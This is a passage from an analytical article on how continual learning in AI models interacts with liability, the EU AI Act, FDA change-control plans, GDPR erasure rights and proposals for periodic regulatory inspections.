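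Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that has taken effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the retrained model for a long time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but may not have been able to detect it. The developer would have understood the risk better but didn't control the later learning, while the software company chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with special risks. Wilf-Townsend doesn't decide which of them should be liable.

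The choice of who is liable could affect where learning happens. If users were liable, small firms might prefer a hosted service that agreed to cover the risk. If developers were liable for everything their models later learned, they would have a strong reason to keep that learning on their own servers or forbid it. Putting liability on companies such as the insurance software firm could support a market of specialists, who might use either hosted or open-weight models.

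Continual learning would also weaken some rules aimed at developers. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use thresholds for training compute to help identify the models that need special attention. A model could be below the threshold when its developer finishes training it and still gain dangerous abilities later. Rules about a developer's internal practices would have a similar gap, since much of the change would happen after release. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for regulators to examine individual copies of a model, or to control how developers let their models change.

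His argument supports expert supervision, but the expert doesn't have to own the model. An insurer could hire a specialist to test the copy on the insurer's own servers. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether personal versions would run on a company's servers, the user's computer or a server the user chose, because the answer depends on technology and regulation that don't exist yet.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

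The AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but the main ones apply only to high-risk systems. High-risk systems include some AI used as a safety component in regulated products, and AI used for listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. A coding assistant that learns a team's ban on a date library would normally be outside these rules.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers of learning systems must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the careers of people it had recommended. If it wrongly rejected applicants from one group, it would have no data on how well they could have done the job, and the bias could reinforce itself. *Robustness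 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's requirements.

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

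A vendor of a hiring tool could, for instance, plan monthly retraining on new applications and set a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. Updates within those limits wouldn't need a new assessment. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate them. Routine retraining on the past year's applications is harder to classify, because it may slightly change how the tool performs for different groups.

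Even a planned update can cause problems in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery, and its score influences separate systems that advise on anaesthetics and watch for complications. The vendor retrains the risk system on more recent patients, within its approved plan. The other systems haven't changed, but they now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested. Giving developers more control wouldn't necessarily help, because each vendor controls only its own product, and the hospital may be in the best position to detect the problem.

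The Act doesn't require learning to happen in a data centre. A vendor could let copies on customers' own machines learn within limits it sets. But a customer that makes a substantial modification itself legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Planning, testing and documenting changes also costs less per customer for a vendor with many customers. For high-risk uses, the rules therefore favour established vendors over firms that want to teach their own models, whether or not the vendor's product runs in the cloud.

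This advantage has limits. For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. When another firm becomes the new provider, the European Union's 2026 amendments also require the original provider to give it documentation, information about known failure modes and some technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

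Most of these obligations are not yet in force. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 43 is outside the postponed part of the Act, but it will have little practical effect until there are requirements to assess systems against. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendments don't specify whether continual learning alone would count as such a change.

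### Retraining general-purpose and open models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), someone who modifies such a model doesn't always become its provider under the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission suggests that they do if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

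Continual learning would rarely reach this threshold. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a third of its training would be about 4.9 trillion. A firm that trained its copy on 100 million tokens of lessons every day would take about 135 years to reach that amount, even if regulators added all the updates together. The copy could therefore change a great deal in its first year without reaching the threshold.

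This makes it easier for firms to retrain open-weight models. But Orrick points out that if a change is too small to create a new model, the law doesn't make clear who must ensure the change complies. The model's documentation could become outdated with no one responsible for correcting it.

Private individuals have even fewer duties. The definition of a deployer in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that AI systems released under free and open-source licences are also largely exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. Someone who teaches an open model at home to write in their own style would face little regulation under the Act, and less than a commercial service would.

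### Planned changes to medical software

The United States has a similar approach for medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. In these plans, manufacturers describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes may still need one.

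Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung disease in X-ray images. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects a set share of known cases and doesn't raise too many false alarms. The plan wouldn't cover using the software to diagnose heart disease, because the original evidence wouldn't show that it was safe for that purpose.

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain whether an update will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. A device can therefore learn locally, without connecting to a central model. But the manufacturer has to justify and document that learning, so the guidance favours manufacturers' control without favouring the cloud. A small company with one narrow product may be able to manage this, but a large company with a general medical assistant might not, because it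 would have to describe in advance what the assistant could learn from thousands of different jobs.

The EU's exception for planned changes has the same limit. Both systems work well when a developer can predict what needs to change, such as a model's response to a new scanner. They are much less suitable for an assistant valued mainly for learning things its developer didn't anticipate.

### Deleting personal data from weights

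Besides the right to data portability, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. The right has exceptions, such as for data a company needs for a legal claim. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act generally leave data protection law unchanged.

A company can comply with a deletion request fairly easily if the data is in an assistant's notes. If the data is in the weights, the company may have to delete the whole model or adapter and retrain it on the remaining records. Retraining is practical for a small adapter but extremely expensive for a leading model with many users.

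Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that the answer varies by model, depending partly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data. Authorities can in some cases order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

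The right to erasure therefore gives companies a reason to avoid pooling what models learn from individual users in one shared model. Notes and separate adapters are safer because a provider can delete one person's without affecting anyone else's. But an adapter trained on one user's work may also contain information about colleagues or clients, who have rights of their own.

Moving the model to a firm's own servers doesn't remove these duties, because the firm is still responsible for the personal data it uses. An individual who trains a model purely for personal or household purposes is usually exempt. Otherwise, the right to erasure favours learning that can be deleted separately, whether in the cloud or on local hardware.

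### Monthly or quarterly inspections

Patel argues that governments shouldn't lock in safety rules based on a single test between training and release, because he thinks that moment will lose its special importance if models learn every day. If governments want to evaluate model providers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections. His criticism applies only partly to the AI Act, which already anticipates learning after release but makes an exception for it only if the changes are predicted.

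Inspections could catch changes that nobody predicted, including changes in a company's internal models if the law allowed inspectors to examine them. But a model with a new version every five hours could go through more than 400 between quarterly inspections. Inspectors would need records of the updates in between, and the company would need its own tests and the ability to pause learning immediately. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that auditors may need continuous access to the training data, the updates and the current weights.

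The EU now has some of the necessary powers. Its AI Office can carry out remote or on-site inspections, copy records, and order companies to explain their AI systems and preserve data about them. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. They don't set the regular schedule that Patel proposes, and they mostly apply to systems already on the market or in use.

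Separate copies would be as hard for regulators to inspect as they are for providers to test. If thousands of firms retrained open-weight models on their own machines, regulators would have to inspect a sample or rely on the firms' own tests. Regulators could concentrate on firms whose models make medical or hiring decisions. A personal model might contain years of its owner's work and conversations, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual users' copies could raise serious privacy concerns.
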